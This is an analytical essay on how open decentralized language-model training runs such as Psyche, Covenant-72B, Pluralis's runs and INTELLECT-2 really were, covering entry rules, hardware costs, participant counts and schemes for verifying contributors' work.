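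A whitelist makes all of this less urgent. The operator knows who runs each node, one party cannot easily pose as thirty, and a cloud company with a reputation and a contract has little reason to spoil a model. Approved suppliers can still have faulty or hacked machines, but they are unlikely to undermine the checks on purpose. Nous also had engineering reasons for a controlled start. Its goals for the testnet included better handling of failed nodes and missing data, and it required hardware to deliver work in reasonable time.

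Some operators avoid comparing results altogether and test whether a contribution improves the model, as Gauntlet does.

### What has opened since

In its defence, Nous disclosed the whitelist before the first Psyche run and described it as a stage. Starting with a whitelist also makes technical sense, because Nous has to know how much honest nodes normally differ before it can set a tolerance, and it can measure that most reliably on machines whose owners it trusts. A whitelisted run may therefore produce the data that an open one needs. Nous has also published Psyche's code, so others can study the system.

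Nous Research wrote much less about entry in its later posts. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company closed the Consilience run and announced several new ones in parallel, along with support for more kinds of training. It did not say that outsiders could now join, though it did say that the blockchain program coordinated the runs "with no human intermediary". A program can enforce a list of approved nodes without human help, but if there is such a list, a person has to decide who goes on it.

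Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model with 36 billion parameters that the company refined on 24 Psyche nodes "spread out through data centers". Nous does not name the suppliers or explain how they were admitted. Judging by the published speed, the nodes were almost certainly servers with several data-centre GPUs each. Together they processed 144,000 tokens a second, or 6,000 per node. By the rule of six, that is about 1.3 quadrillion FLOP a second per node, which is more than the rated peak of an H100. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, a node would have needed three or four H100s. Nous had first trained the same model in the conventional, centralized way and repeated the training on Psyche to compare the two, so it evidently had access to enough hardware to do the job without help from the public.

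There is little evidence about who could join Psyche runs in 2026, and none of it shows a run that accepted machines from the general public. A guide by Spheron, which sells computing power, was online in June 2026 and said participants must meet "the run's authorization requirements". The guide is not very reliable, because it calls Psyche the only protocol that pays its participants directly, although the Gauntlet paper reports a run that had already paid out real money. But its statement about authorization matches what Nous had announced.

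The company's forum also suggests that few members of the public were trying to join. One user asked what the odds were of contributing "in some meaningful way" with a new home computer built around an RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card. The Nous Research topic list shows no activity in that thread after October 2025. In April 2026, the forum's section for offers of computing power, *Psyche Network Compute Contributions*, held only an introductory notice and one discussion, the mining-pool thread of May 2025. Suppliers may well have made their arrangements by email, as Nous had asked them to, so the quiet forum does not prove that nobody joined.

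Whitelisting was a sensible way to begin, and Nous may have kept it because verification proved as hard as the company had warned. But Nous should have set a date for open entry, or a test that its verification had to pass first. It set neither, so outsiders cannot tell whether the whitelist is temporary or permanent.

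## Open rules and costly entry: Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had no whitelist. Lidin and colleagues present it as evidence that an operator can train a large model without choosing the participants, and it is the strongest case so far for permissionless training. It also shows that a formally open run can be nearly closed in practice. Every permissionless run is formally open, but a run is practically open only if many people could take part. Similarly, an auction of old masters may be open to everyone who walks in, though only a few hundred people can afford to bid.

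In its autumn 2025 progress report, Covenant AI wrote that anyone in the world could participate with "no approval process required". It added that participants needed at least eight B200 GPUs, or the equivalent, "to be competitive".

An earlier run on the same platform had the same open entry rules but required much less hardware. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in which a single H100 had time to do more than a node's standard share of the work. At the $1.49 an hour that Prime Intellect once advertised, that node would have cost $36 a day. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the smallest useful machine had eight GPUs of a newer and larger kind.

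### How Gauntlet replaces a whitelist

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of "subnets", separate markets that each have their own task and scoring rules. Templar was subnet 3. In each subnet, people called miners do the work, and validators score them.

To join, a participant registered on the blockchain, opened a folder with a cloud storage company and published the key for reading it. At the end of each round, the participant's node put its pseudo-gradient in the folder. A validator then used the Gauntlet scoring system to choose which pseudo-gradients to apply to the model.

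Gauntlet's main test is whether a submission improves the model. The validator measures the shared model's loss (its error in predicting text), applies a scaled-down version of the submission, and measures the loss again:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the shared model, Δ is the node's pseudo-gradient and β is a small scaling factor. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the node scores 0.004. A node that submitted random numbers would probably raise the loss and get a negative score.

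The validator doesn't have to repeat the node's training, so it avoids the result-comparison problem that delayed Nous Research. Participants may change the standard training program if the result helps. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one, which suggests that some participants found ways to process more text than the program required.

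The loss test alone would not stop copying. Every node can read the others' folders, so a participant could submit someone else's work and score well. To prevent this, the validator assigns each node its own text to train on and tests the submission on both that text and some other text. A node that did its work usually improves the model more on the assigned text, while a copied submission has no such advantage. The validator records +1 when the assigned text shows the larger improvement and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. That average settles near 0.6 for an honest node that earns +1 80 per cent of the time, and near zero for a copier, which earns +1 about half the time.

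Scores vary a lot from one round to the next, and the validator has time to test only some of the nodes (five per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run). It therefore ranks the tested nodes and uses the ranking to update each one's rating, which carries over between rounds, much as chess federations update players' ratings from their games. In simulations, a node that trained on twice as much text rose in the ratings, and one that was three rounds behind dropped.

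The validator also runs some lightweight checks on a larger group of nodes. It checks that each submission arrived on time and in the right format, and that the node's copy of the model matches its own. In the smaller run, each failure cut a node's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row left it at less than a quarter of its earlier value.

Finally, the validator multiplies each node's running average by its rating and accepts the nodes with the highest results. Whoever operates the validator therefore has a good deal of power over the run.

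*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* acknowledges two of Gauntlet's gaps. Some malicious work may pass the tests. For example, a submission could slightly lower the loss while teaching the model some unwanted behaviour. A single extreme submission may also do damage before the node's rating falls. According to Learn Bittensor, extreme submissions did disrupt the whole subnet one Christmas Day, when an attacker sent pseudo-gradients with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours repairing it. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues rescaled the submissions so that no node could dominate the average by sending larger numbers.

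Covenant-72B used Gauntlet to select participants in every round, about every 21 minutes, based on their work, whereas a whitelist fixes who can take part before training begins. Participants didn't have to give their names, but a place in one round didn't guarantee them a place in the next.

### Twenty places

Lidin and colleagues report these figures for participation:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
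| Expected hardware per node | At least eight B200 GPUs |
| Most nodes that could contribute in a round | 20 |
| Nodes that contributed, on average | 16.9 |
| Nodes that submitted work, on average | 24.4 |
| Identifiers that contributed over the whole run | At least 70 |

No rule excluded smaller machines, but they could not have kept up. A server with eight H100s has too little memory for the model and would also have been too slow. In each round, a node had 20 minutes to train on about 11.8 million tokens, which takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the standard estimate. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, eight H100s would need 28 minutes. The "equivalent" of a B200 server was therefore something like two H100 servers with a fast link between them.

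Taking part could also become harder during the run. Covenant AI said it shortened the time allowed for each round when it noticed miners working faster through better code or hardware. Participants also needed considerable skill. Learn Bittensor describes Templar as "technically demanding" because even a slightly late submission brought a large penalty.

The limit of 20 contributors would have kept the run small even if thousands of people had owned suitable servers. Such a limit has technical advantages, since adding nodes lowers the quality of the combined update and every node has to download all the accepted submissions. But it also meant that people who were free to join had to compete for those 20 places.

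On average, three of the 20 places were empty in each round, although seven or eight nodes submitted work that did not enter the model. Lidin and colleagues planned to have a few spare nodes so that a replacement would be ready when one dropped out. They also say that some submissions failed the checks or were of low quality. In all, the run discarded about 31 per cent of submissions.

Low participation also forced a change to the training plan. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, on a timetable they set in advance. With fewer nodes, each step covers less text, so training needs more steps to get through the same amount. The main phase would have taken about 4,600 rounds with all 20 places filled, compared with about 5,500 at the actual average participation. To extend the timetable, Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate constant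 for 13,500 steps from around step 80,000, equivalent to almost a week of training. Covenant AI originally aimed to train the model on at least 1.2 trillion tokens, but the finished model had trained on about 1.1 trillion.

Lidin and colleagues describe participation as close to the maximum throughout. TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*, an article on a Bittensor trade site, treats this as proof that open participation can sustain a long run. The run did finish, and an average of 16.9 is a good turnout when anyone can leave at any moment. But the run was open to the whole world, paid its participants and had room for only 20 servers. Those places would have been easier to fill if many people had been able and willing to supply a server.

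### Seventy identifiers

During training, the model's public description page, *Covenant72B*, listed "20+" participants. The later figure of 70 covers the whole run, just as INTELLECT-1's count of 30 suppliers covers the whole of its own run.

Lidin and colleagues counted 70 identifiers, under which participants register on the blockchain, but did not trace their owners. Because an identifier can pass to a new owner, they call 70 a lower bound on the number of distinct participants. This would be right if nobody held more than one identifier, but one owner can hold several. There would have been 140 participants if every identifier had changed hands once and nobody held two, but 14 if each owner had held five. So 70 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of independent suppliers.

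Gauntlet can't settle the question, because it checks for duplicate work, not shared ownership. Someone with five B200 servers could have registered five nodes, trained each on its own assigned text and passed every test honestly. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* mentions people who register several times, and its payment formula discourages them from splitting ten GPUs into ten weak nodes. An owner of several full-strength servers had much less reason to combine them, since the validator in the smaller run gave every accepted node equal weight regardless of its computing power.

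Shared ownership would make a large difference to how independent the supply was. If 17 nodes with equal weight have 17 owners, the effective number of suppliers is 17. If one person owns five of them and the other 12 have separate owners, it falls to

N = 1 / ((5/17)² + 12 × (1/17)²) ≈ 7.8

Covenant-72B has no public list of participants' names like the one for INTELLECT-1. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes Bittensor's founding paper as saying that miners can exist "globally and anonymously". In the market report *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar calls the subnet's miners "potentially anonymous". He sees this as a difficulty for Covenant AI, which left Bittensor in April 2026 and might not be able to take the miners with it. TAO Daily reports that participants joined from several regions, but identifies none of them.

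Covenant AI might have run some of the nodes itself, as Prime Intellect did in INTELLECT-1. Nothing suggests that it did, but a count of anonymous identifiers can't rule it out. Some participants may also have rented their machines through Covenant AI, which was building a rental platform called Basilica with its own training runs in mind. MCP Market's *templar miner management*, a guide for Templar miners, tells them to get their GPUs there, but it doesn't show how many did.

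The number of identifiers gives a rough idea of how long participants stayed. A node handled 11.8 million tokens in each round, so 1.1 trillion tokens works out to about 93,000 accepted submissions, or 1,330 per identifier if there were exactly 70. That is nearly 20 days of continuous work, or less if there were more identifiers. The typical node was probably there for weeks, which suggests that the participants were serious operators.

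### What a node cost, and who paid

Few public prices for B200 rental are dated, but one can be estimated from a social-media post. Ren (2026) reported on 17 May 2026 that the price of an older GPU, the H200, had risen by 29 per cent overnight to $6.40 an hour at one cloud company and was now higher than the B200's. The H200 had therefore cost about $4.96 an hour the day before. If the B200 was more expensive than the H200 that day and its price had not changed since, it cost between $4.96 and $6.40 an hour.

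Renting the minimum machine, eight B200s, would have cost about $950 to $1,230 a day (192 GPU-hours), or $29,000 to $37,000 for 30 days. The 20 days of accepted work per identifier would have cost $19,000 to $24,000, at least five times the cost of the average contribution to INTELLECT-1. Participants probably paid less, because the post's prices date from a shortage two months after Lidin and colleagues reported the run. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, an unsigned blog article, estimates $30,000 to $40,000 for each B200, so buying eight would have cost $240,000 to $320,000, without the rest of the server.

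Unlike the donors to INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B's participants could recover their costs. The validator published its scores on the blockchain, and Bittensor paid miners according to them. Since February 2025 each subnet has had its own token, which miners could exchange for TAO to pay the rent on their hardware. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the payment formula squared the difference between each node's score and the lowest score. This favoured participants with powerful machines, because a node that scored twice as far above the lowest as another earned four times as much.

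The money came from people who bought tokens, not from users of the model, which Covenant AI gave away. Token buyers therefore helped pay for the run, although they supplied no machines.

Lidin and colleagues do not say how much participants earned, but we can estimate it roughly. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the subnet destroyed half of the miners' tokens during the run and raised the share to at least 95 per cent afterwards, to avoid paying miners for idle machines. One winner then received the remaining 5 per cent, about $5,000 a day, so all the miners' tokens were worth about $100,000 a day. At that value, the half paid out during the run comes to about $2,050 a day for each of the 24.4 active nodes, which is more than the rent.

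However, this estimate uses the token's price after a steep rise, which Own Your Mind puts at 444 per cent in March 2026. At the earlier price, the same tokens would have been worth only about $380 a day, less than half of the rent in May. The true figure for the autumn and winter depends on token prices and rents at the time, and individual nodes differed widely from the average. But taking part was a financial risk. Someone who sold tokens every week to pay the rent may have lost money, while someone who could afford to keep them until the end of March may have made a large profit. This risk could help explain why some places stayed empty.

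The payments would have been steadier in tokens than in dollars. In December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of new TAO it issued each day. Gaspar explains that this reduced the amounts Bittensor added to the pools in which people trade subnet tokens, but did not change the number of subnet tokens that miners received. Noda (2026), in *Bittensor's 72B DeepSeek Moment*, an article on a blockchain company's blog, writes instead that the halving left subnets with fewer tokens to distribute, and that it made validators more selective.

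It is also unclear how well Bittensor as a whole rewards good work. *Bittensor Protocol* analyses nearly two years of data from all the active subnets and finds that stake, the amount of cryptocurrency a participant has committed to the network, strongly predicts earnings, while performance has only a weak effect. These results cover the whole network, and Gauntlet may have done better than the average subnet.

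### Commodity internet and commodity hardware

Many readers will have seen accounts of Covenant-72B that make the run sound much more open than it was. Noda describes 70 independent contributors with "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections". TAO Daily refers to commodity hardware in its article on the destroyed tokens, and its earlier article says that "anyone with GPUs" could join and that the hardware varied widely. Both quote Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, who compared the run to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers.

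Lidin and colleagues use "commodity" for the internet links, not for the GPUs. Participants had at least eight B200s each, and some had more. The 70 are unique identifiers, and the paper doesn't claim that they were independent. Another post on the same blog, a month before Noda's, had correctly given eight B200s per node, so the error arose as people retold the story. Own Your Mind also distinguishes commodity internet from commodity hardware, and concludes that the run was decentralized "between research labs, not between individuals". That goes too far, because an individual with enough money could have rented a server, and nobody knows how many did.

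The claim about home connections is doubtful too. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average over links of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Some homes have connections that fast, but the reported time doesn't fit the size of the files. Each value a node sent took 14 bits, two for the value and 12 for its position, so a submission was about 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, each node had to download 19 submissions, or 37 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. To finish in 70 seconds, a node would need more than 4 gigabits per second.

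The nodes may have moved some of the data while they were training, or the reported units may be wrong. At 500 megabytes per second, rather than 500 megabits, the download would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. Lidin and colleagues quote figures from an experiment with a smaller model that show the same mismatch. Whatever the explanation, a node in a full round had to download 37 gigabytes about 68 times a day, or about 2.5 terabytes daily. A server in a data centre can do this easily, but few home connections could keep it up for weeks.

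### Entry by price and entry by approval

Covenant-72B was still not a whitelisted run, because Lidin and colleagues took the choice of participants away from the operator. People without B200s could rent them, borrow money or find partners, while those whom Nous Research turned away could do nothing about it. Covenant AI did not need to know who participants were or why they wanted to join. The price of a given machine also tends to fall as newer ones appear, whereas an operator can keep a whitelist for as long as it likes.

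The difference between permissionless and whitelisted runs matters most to people who expect an operator to refuse them. For example, a researcher in a country that American companies avoid could in principle have contributed to Covenant-72B if they could get the hardware. The difference matters much less to people who hope ordinary users will train models together. A whitelisted run that approved thousands of owners of home computers would be more open in practice than a permissionless one with 20 places for B200 servers.

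High entry costs will also be hard to avoid in more ambitious runs. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the leading models. He thinks distributed training could shift power from a few large companies to a wider group, but only if it catches up with those companies. That would require larger models, and so more memory in every node that holds a whole copy.

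In a talk summarised in TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, and Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, acknowledged that the need for powerful GPUs limited how far the network could grow. They described plans to let groups of smaller machines, including consumer graphics cards, act as a single participant and share the reward. Such pools would make joining cheaper, but each would need an organiser, who could decide whom to let in.

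## Consumer hardware: the runs home computers could join

Volunteers were training language models on modest machines several years before Covenant-72B. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes sahajBERT, a Bengali model that volunteers trained in eight days on a few dozen cheap GPUs, some from free cloud services. Training was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, a data-centre GPU of the time. But sahajBERT had only 17 million parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, it took up about 0.3 gigabytes, so any volunteer's card could hold the whole model.

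Training a model with 7.5 billion parameters takes 120 gigabytes of memory, and training one with 32 billion takes 512. To include home computers in runs of that size, an operator has to give each one a smaller task. Pluralis Research split the model so that each node held only a few layers. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, most nodes used the model to write answers, which takes much less memory, and a separate group of machines did the training.

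### Splitting the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. An operator can divide the layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and place each stage on different nodes. The first stage processes a passage of text and sends its output, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last stage measures the model's error. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each node uses them to adjust its layers. Each stage runs on several nodes, so the others can carry on when one leaves, and these nodes average their copies of the stage from time to time.

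Long (2024) of Pluralis argued in *Decentralized Training Looms* that memory was a smaller obstacle than people assumed, because one layer of even a 70-billion-parameter model takes only about 2 gigabytes. Traffic between the stages is harder to handle. In Pluralis's 2026 run, the activations for one 4,096-token passage, at 5,120 numbers per token, came to 671 megabits. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second line would take more than three seconds, while a typical node in the middle stages needed about 0.28 seconds to process them.

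Pluralis got round this by restricting what the layers can produce. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and every layer can produce only multiples of (1, 2, 2). To send (5, 10, 10), a node need only send the 5, because the receiver knows the pattern and can rebuild the rest. Pluralis used about 51 such patterns for activations of 5,120 numbers. If X is the activations, without the part that both nodes already know, and U is the table of patterns that all the stages share, the sender computes C and the receiver recovers X:

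C = X · U, and then X = C · Uᵀ

This compression loses no information, because no layer can add anything outside the shared patterns. It shrinks the message a hundredfold, to less than 7 megabits. But the restriction makes the model less flexible. According to *Agora*, the 2026 model had 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have had about 12 billion.

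This approach also gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the nodes have more time to send each message.

### The volunteer run of 2025

In September 2025 Pluralis invited the public to help train a 7.5-billion-parameter model in a project called Node0. Participants needed at least a consumer GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the project's instructions, *node0*. A well-equipped gaming computer has this. No other run in the table is known to have worked with a machine that small.

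*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the developers' account by James Snewin, reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world took part. That is probably a total for the whole run, like INTELLECT-1's 30 suppliers. The model seems to have had 32 stages of one layer each, and Snewin writes that a stage had far fewer than 50 nodes in practice, so well under 1,600 nodes could have been working at once.

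The 1,700 are GPUs, and one person may have supplied several. They also did not have to be in people's homes. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from Spheron, which sells computing power, explains how to join from a rented machine and lists two data-centre GPUs, the A100 and H100, alongside a gaming card. Pluralis describes the hardware as "consumer-grade", but its count does not separate home computers from rented servers.

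The GPUs did less work than their number suggests. Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a page that lists the company's runs, gives 36.6 billion tokens for this one. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 3 per cent of INTELLECT-1's compute. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, one server with eight H100s could have done the run in a little over six days. That is about 43 minutes of H100 time for each of the 1,700 GPUs. A 3090, an older gaming card, has about a twenty-eighth of an H100's rated speed by Snewin's figures, so the average contribution would be about 20 hours on such a card. The real time was probably longer, since home machines spend more of their time waiting for data.

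Much of the difficulty was keeping so many unreliable machines synchronized. Whenever the copies of a stage averaged their updates, some nodes dropped out or arrived late, and in the worst cases a node averaged with only a tenth of its peers. Exchanges failed too often for Pluralis to repeat each one, so it let training continue and accepted that the copies would drift apart.

Other roles did not use the volunteers' GPUs. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, passed activations from stage to stage, and an "authorizer" decided which nodes could join. Pluralis presumably ran the authorizer itself, as it did in its next run. Snewin calls the run's verification weak because it checked only that a node was running the official software.

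### The machines in the 2026 run

Pluralis held a larger run from 14 May to 23 June 2026, the one on mixed GPUs in the table of runs. *Agora* contains much fuller hardware data than the accounts of the 2025 run. It also keeps apart the people who tried to join, those who got in, and those who were at work at a given moment:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses that asked to join | 612 |
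| Addresses admitted at least once | 208 |
| Contributor nodes over the whole run | 330 |
| Contributor nodes at work at once, after the first days | about 61 |

The 330 nodes came from only 208 addresses, so some contributors must have supplied several nodes or moved between connections. Around the 40,000th training step, a large group of nodes left at once. *Agora* suggests that one owner may have withdrawn, or a hosting company or network may have failed. Any of these would mean the nodes in the group were less independent than they looked.

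Joining required a better machine than in 2025. A node needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The RAM requirement would exclude most home computers, including many with a suitable GPU. Pluralis required so much RAM because each node stored the optimizer's values there to free memory on the GPU.

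Pluralis also set an upper limit, excluding the more powerful data-centre GPUs to show that its system could do without them. The only data-centre model it admitted was the L40S, a relative of a workstation card. *Agora* describes the contributors' GPUs as "predominantly consumer", and over the whole run 55 per cent of the nodes did have a gaming card, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. Another 22 per cent had an L40S, and the remaining 23 per cent had workstation cards.

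Gaming cards made up a smaller share of the nodes active at any given moment, about 49 per cent in late May and 40 per cent in late June. By late June the L40S had become the most common single GPU model. Owners of gaming cards evidently joined and left more often than other participants did.

A gaming card may also sit in a server. Half of the nodes reported at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, more than almost any home computer can hold. Some may have been rented slices of a larger machine that reported the whole machine's memory, but that machine would still have been a server. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second, which is possible in a home but fast for one. Pluralis says that its runs combine GPUs at home, instances from large cloud companies, and machines that small operators rent out on GPU marketplaces. It gives no proportions, but the memory figures suggest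 that homes supplied fewer than half of the nodes in 2026.

### How much of the work the contributors did

Contributors could join only the five middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, with 8 and 16 nodes, and kept four of its own nodes in each middle stage, for a total of 44. The remaining 60 places were for contributors.

*Agora* does not divide the computing power between Pluralis and the contributors, but its figures for each stage allow an estimate. All the GPUs together had a rated capacity of about 39,700 trillion operations a second, of which 27,700 were in the middle stages. In the first and last stages, each Pluralis node had about 504. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were of the same kind, the contributors supplied

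27,700 − (20 × 504) ≈ 17,600

That is 44 per cent of the run's capacity, or about 290 per contributor node, which is a plausible average for the cards they had.

The contributors' share of the useful work was smaller. The middle stages turned 19 to 22 per cent of their rated capacity into useful training, against 36 to 39 per cent in the two stages that Pluralis ran alone. If each middle stage's useful work is divided in proportion to capacity, the contributors did about 35 per cent of the run's total. Their slower connections probably made their true share lower still. At one point, when the run had 61 nodes rather than a hundred or so, Pluralis' public dashboard showed the contributors' share of capacity as 8 per cent.

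Pluralis' nodes also did the averaging, because an unreliable node in that role could have spoiled it for everyone. Contributors sent their parameters to these nodes and received the averages back. The company's trainers routed the text through the stages, and its authorizer admitted each node and assigned it to a stage. *Agora* acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". That is more accurate than its opening claim that no single party ever has the complete model, because Pluralis trained every stage alone for the first 5,000 steps and had nodes in all of them until the end.

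Contributors still did a third of the work on an 8.6-billion-parameter model, far more than volunteers with single cards could have done if each had needed to hold the whole model. The finished run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as many as INTELLECT-1, and trained on nearly 14 times as much text as the volunteer run of 2025. It processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of GPU capacity as a cluster of H100s in one place. The model's final error was close to that of a centralized comparison run, though that comparison covered less than half of the training.

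It is less clear that thousands of people could take part in this way. Pluralis turned away 404 of the 612 addresses, nearly always because the run was full, but only tens of them tried to join on a typical day. The limit of 60 had a technical basis. Each extra copy of a stage adds messages to every round of averaging and makes the copies more likely to drift apart. An operator could instead divide the model into more stages, but every passage then has to cross the internet more times. Both effects limit the number of useful places in a run for a model of a given size.

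In September 2026 Pluralis tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. The nodes passed activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers, which removed one of the company's roles. Pluralis' entry on the test gives no figures for the hardware or the number of contributors.

### Splitting the job

Prime Intellect started its reinforcement learning run, INTELLECT-2, from QwQ-32B, a model that could already reason about mathematics and write programs. In each round, the contributors' nodes generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems. An answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if not, with a deduction for missing a requested length. The training machines then adjusted the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and sent the new version to the nodes for the next round.

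Writing answers takes much less memory than training. A node stores only the parameters, at 2 bytes each, and some working space, with no gradients or optimizer values. That cuts the requirement for a 32-billion-parameter model from 512 gigabytes to a little over 60. The nodes also don't have to exchange anything with one another. They download a model, upload text, and can work at different speeds.

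Prime Intellect had promised to open participation to people with consumer graphics cards, and *INTELLECT-2* states that consumer-grade GPUs can do this work, but it gives no minimum hardware requirement. The model's files came to 62 gigabytes, so three 24-gigabyte cards could just hold them, with 10 gigabytes left for the text in progress. A typical home computer with one card could not. Its owner might have made the model fit by storing the parameters less precisely, but the run's checks were designed to reject work from a model altered in this way. A group of home computers could also split the model's layers among them, as in Pluralis' runs. *INTELLECT-2* discusses this only as a possibility, but Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect later did it for SYNTHETIC-2, a project that produced training data.

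A home internet connection would have been another obstacle. Each new version of the model took an average of 14 minutes to reach the nodes, at about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 83 minutes. The training machines completed a round in about 22 minutes, so a node with the slower connection would start work with a model almost four rounds old. Prime Intellect designed the run for a delay of two rounds and normally discarded answers from outdated versions. Someone with a rack of gaming cards and a fast connection could therefore join INTELLECT-2, but it was hardly open to people with a single gaming computer.

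### Who contributed to INTELLECT-2

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the INTELLECT-2 run. *INTELLECT-2* thanks 18 contributors in its acknowledgements, mostly by online handles such as "@oldmankotaro". Two handles, "@samsja19" and "@jackminong", match the names of Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong, who worked on the run at Prime Intellect, so at most 16 contributors came from outside. If the list is complete, the contributors supplied an average of more than 40 nodes each, which would fit companies or investors with many machines better than hobbyists with one. But the list may leave people out, and we do not know whether Epoch AI counted whole servers or single GPUs as nodes.

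It is also unclear how many of the 800 were active or had work accepted. A machine registered itself after the software had checked its hardware and connection. It then waited for an invitation from a program called the orchestrator, and became an active contributor when it accepted. Each file of answers it sent in after that could still fail the checks, so an active machine might have had no work accepted. Epoch AI describes the 800 as nodes whose output the run coordinated, which suggests that they were active at some point, but *INTELLECT-2* doesn't give the number of machines that registered, became active or had work accepted.

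Prime Intellect did not publish a breakdown by GPU type, so we cannot tell whether consumer cards did most of the contributed work or almost none of it. *INTELLECT-2* does mention "full H100 nodes" among the contributors and notes that they finished their batches sooner.

The division of work between writing answers and training is better documented. Writing answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so the contributors accounted for a little over 80 per cent of the total. This is more than twice the contributors' estimated share of the work in Pluralis' 2026 run, but some of the computation had no effect on the model. Training compares the scores of 16 answers to each problem, so the model cannot learn from a set with identical scores. Prime Intellect discarded such sets and asked the nodes for more, which raised the contributors' share of the computation.

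The other 20 per cent included every change to the model. *INTELLECT-2* describes "a trusted training cluster" but does not name its owner. Prime Intellect, the operator, presumably owned or rented it. The need for 512 gigabytes of fast memory suggests at least one large server. The machines that distributed the model and checked the answers were also "trusted" and separate from the contributors' nodes. The orchestrator was centralized.

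### How Prime Intellect checked the answers

Nous Research found it hard to verify a node's training, because two honest nodes can produce slightly different updates. Checking text a node has generated is easier, because the validator has the same model and can run the text through it to see whether the model could have produced it.

Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, checks the numbers the model computes just before it chooses each token. The node makes a compact fingerprint of these numbers every 32 tokens and submits it with the answer. The validator recomputes the numbers from the text and compares them with the fingerprint. This comparison tolerates small differences between GPUs but detects when a node has used a different or less precise model.

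Checking tokens is faster than generating them. A node that generates 10,000 tokens must run the model 10,000 times in succession, since each token depends on the ones before it. The validator already has all the tokens, so it can process them together, up to 100 times faster. It also checked only a random sample of the files, which usually took less than a minute. Node operators could not predict which files it would pick, so they had a reason to be honest in all of them.

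A dishonest node could still try to save effort in other ways, and Prime Intellect added checks for three of them:

- **A smaller model.** The node writes the answer with a small, fast model, then runs the text once through the real one to get a valid fingerprint. The real model would have considered many of the chosen tokens unlikely, so the validator looks for an excess of unlikely tokens.
- **Short answers.** The node stops early to avoid the cost of a long answer. The validator accepts an ending only if the answer has reached the maximum length or the model gave the ending a probability above 10 per cent.
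- **Easy problems.** The node picks problems that it can finish quickly. To prevent this, the software draws the problems from a number based on the node's address, the round and how many files the node has already submitted. The validator can repeat the draw.

A node whose file failed received a penalty and lost its place in the run.

These checks establish that the right model generated the answers, but they appear to leave a gap in the scoring. The nodes themselves ran the programs that the model wrote and reported the scores. *INTELLECT-2* describes only one check on a reported score, which is that it lies within the permitted range. A node could therefore generate its answers honestly and still mark a wrong one as correct, since 1 is a permitted score. A validator could close the gap by rescoring some answers, which takes little computation for mathematics problems. Cheating this way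 also brings little benefit, since false scores save no computing time, though someone who wanted to damage the model would have more reason to try it.

### INTELLECT-3

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does, because the nodes exchange little data and most of the work needs less memory. Prime Intellect expected generating answers to take up a growing share of the computing, which would let contributors do a larger part of the work. But according to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, with a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

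Epoch AI does not give the company's reason. It thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, since both runs used the same kind of asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which nodes write answers with a slightly outdated model while training continues. That may prove right, but a centralized run can show only that the training method works at a larger scale, not that more outside contributors would join or that their machines would be good enough.

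## Censorship resistance: who could have stopped or steered the runs

Some supporters of distributed training want both wide participation and training that nobody can suppress. In the post that launched Consilience, Nous Research wrote that coordination on the Solana blockchain made its Psyche network "censorship-resistant". The TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* similarly describes Covenant-72B as having "no central datacenter, no single owner, and no gatekeeping".

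Training is censorship-resistant if no single party, or small group, can exclude a participant, halt the run or change its result against the others' will. The argument that distributed runs have this property goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can join the run.
2. No single party can halt it.
3. No single party decides what enters the model.
4. Therefore the training resists censorship.

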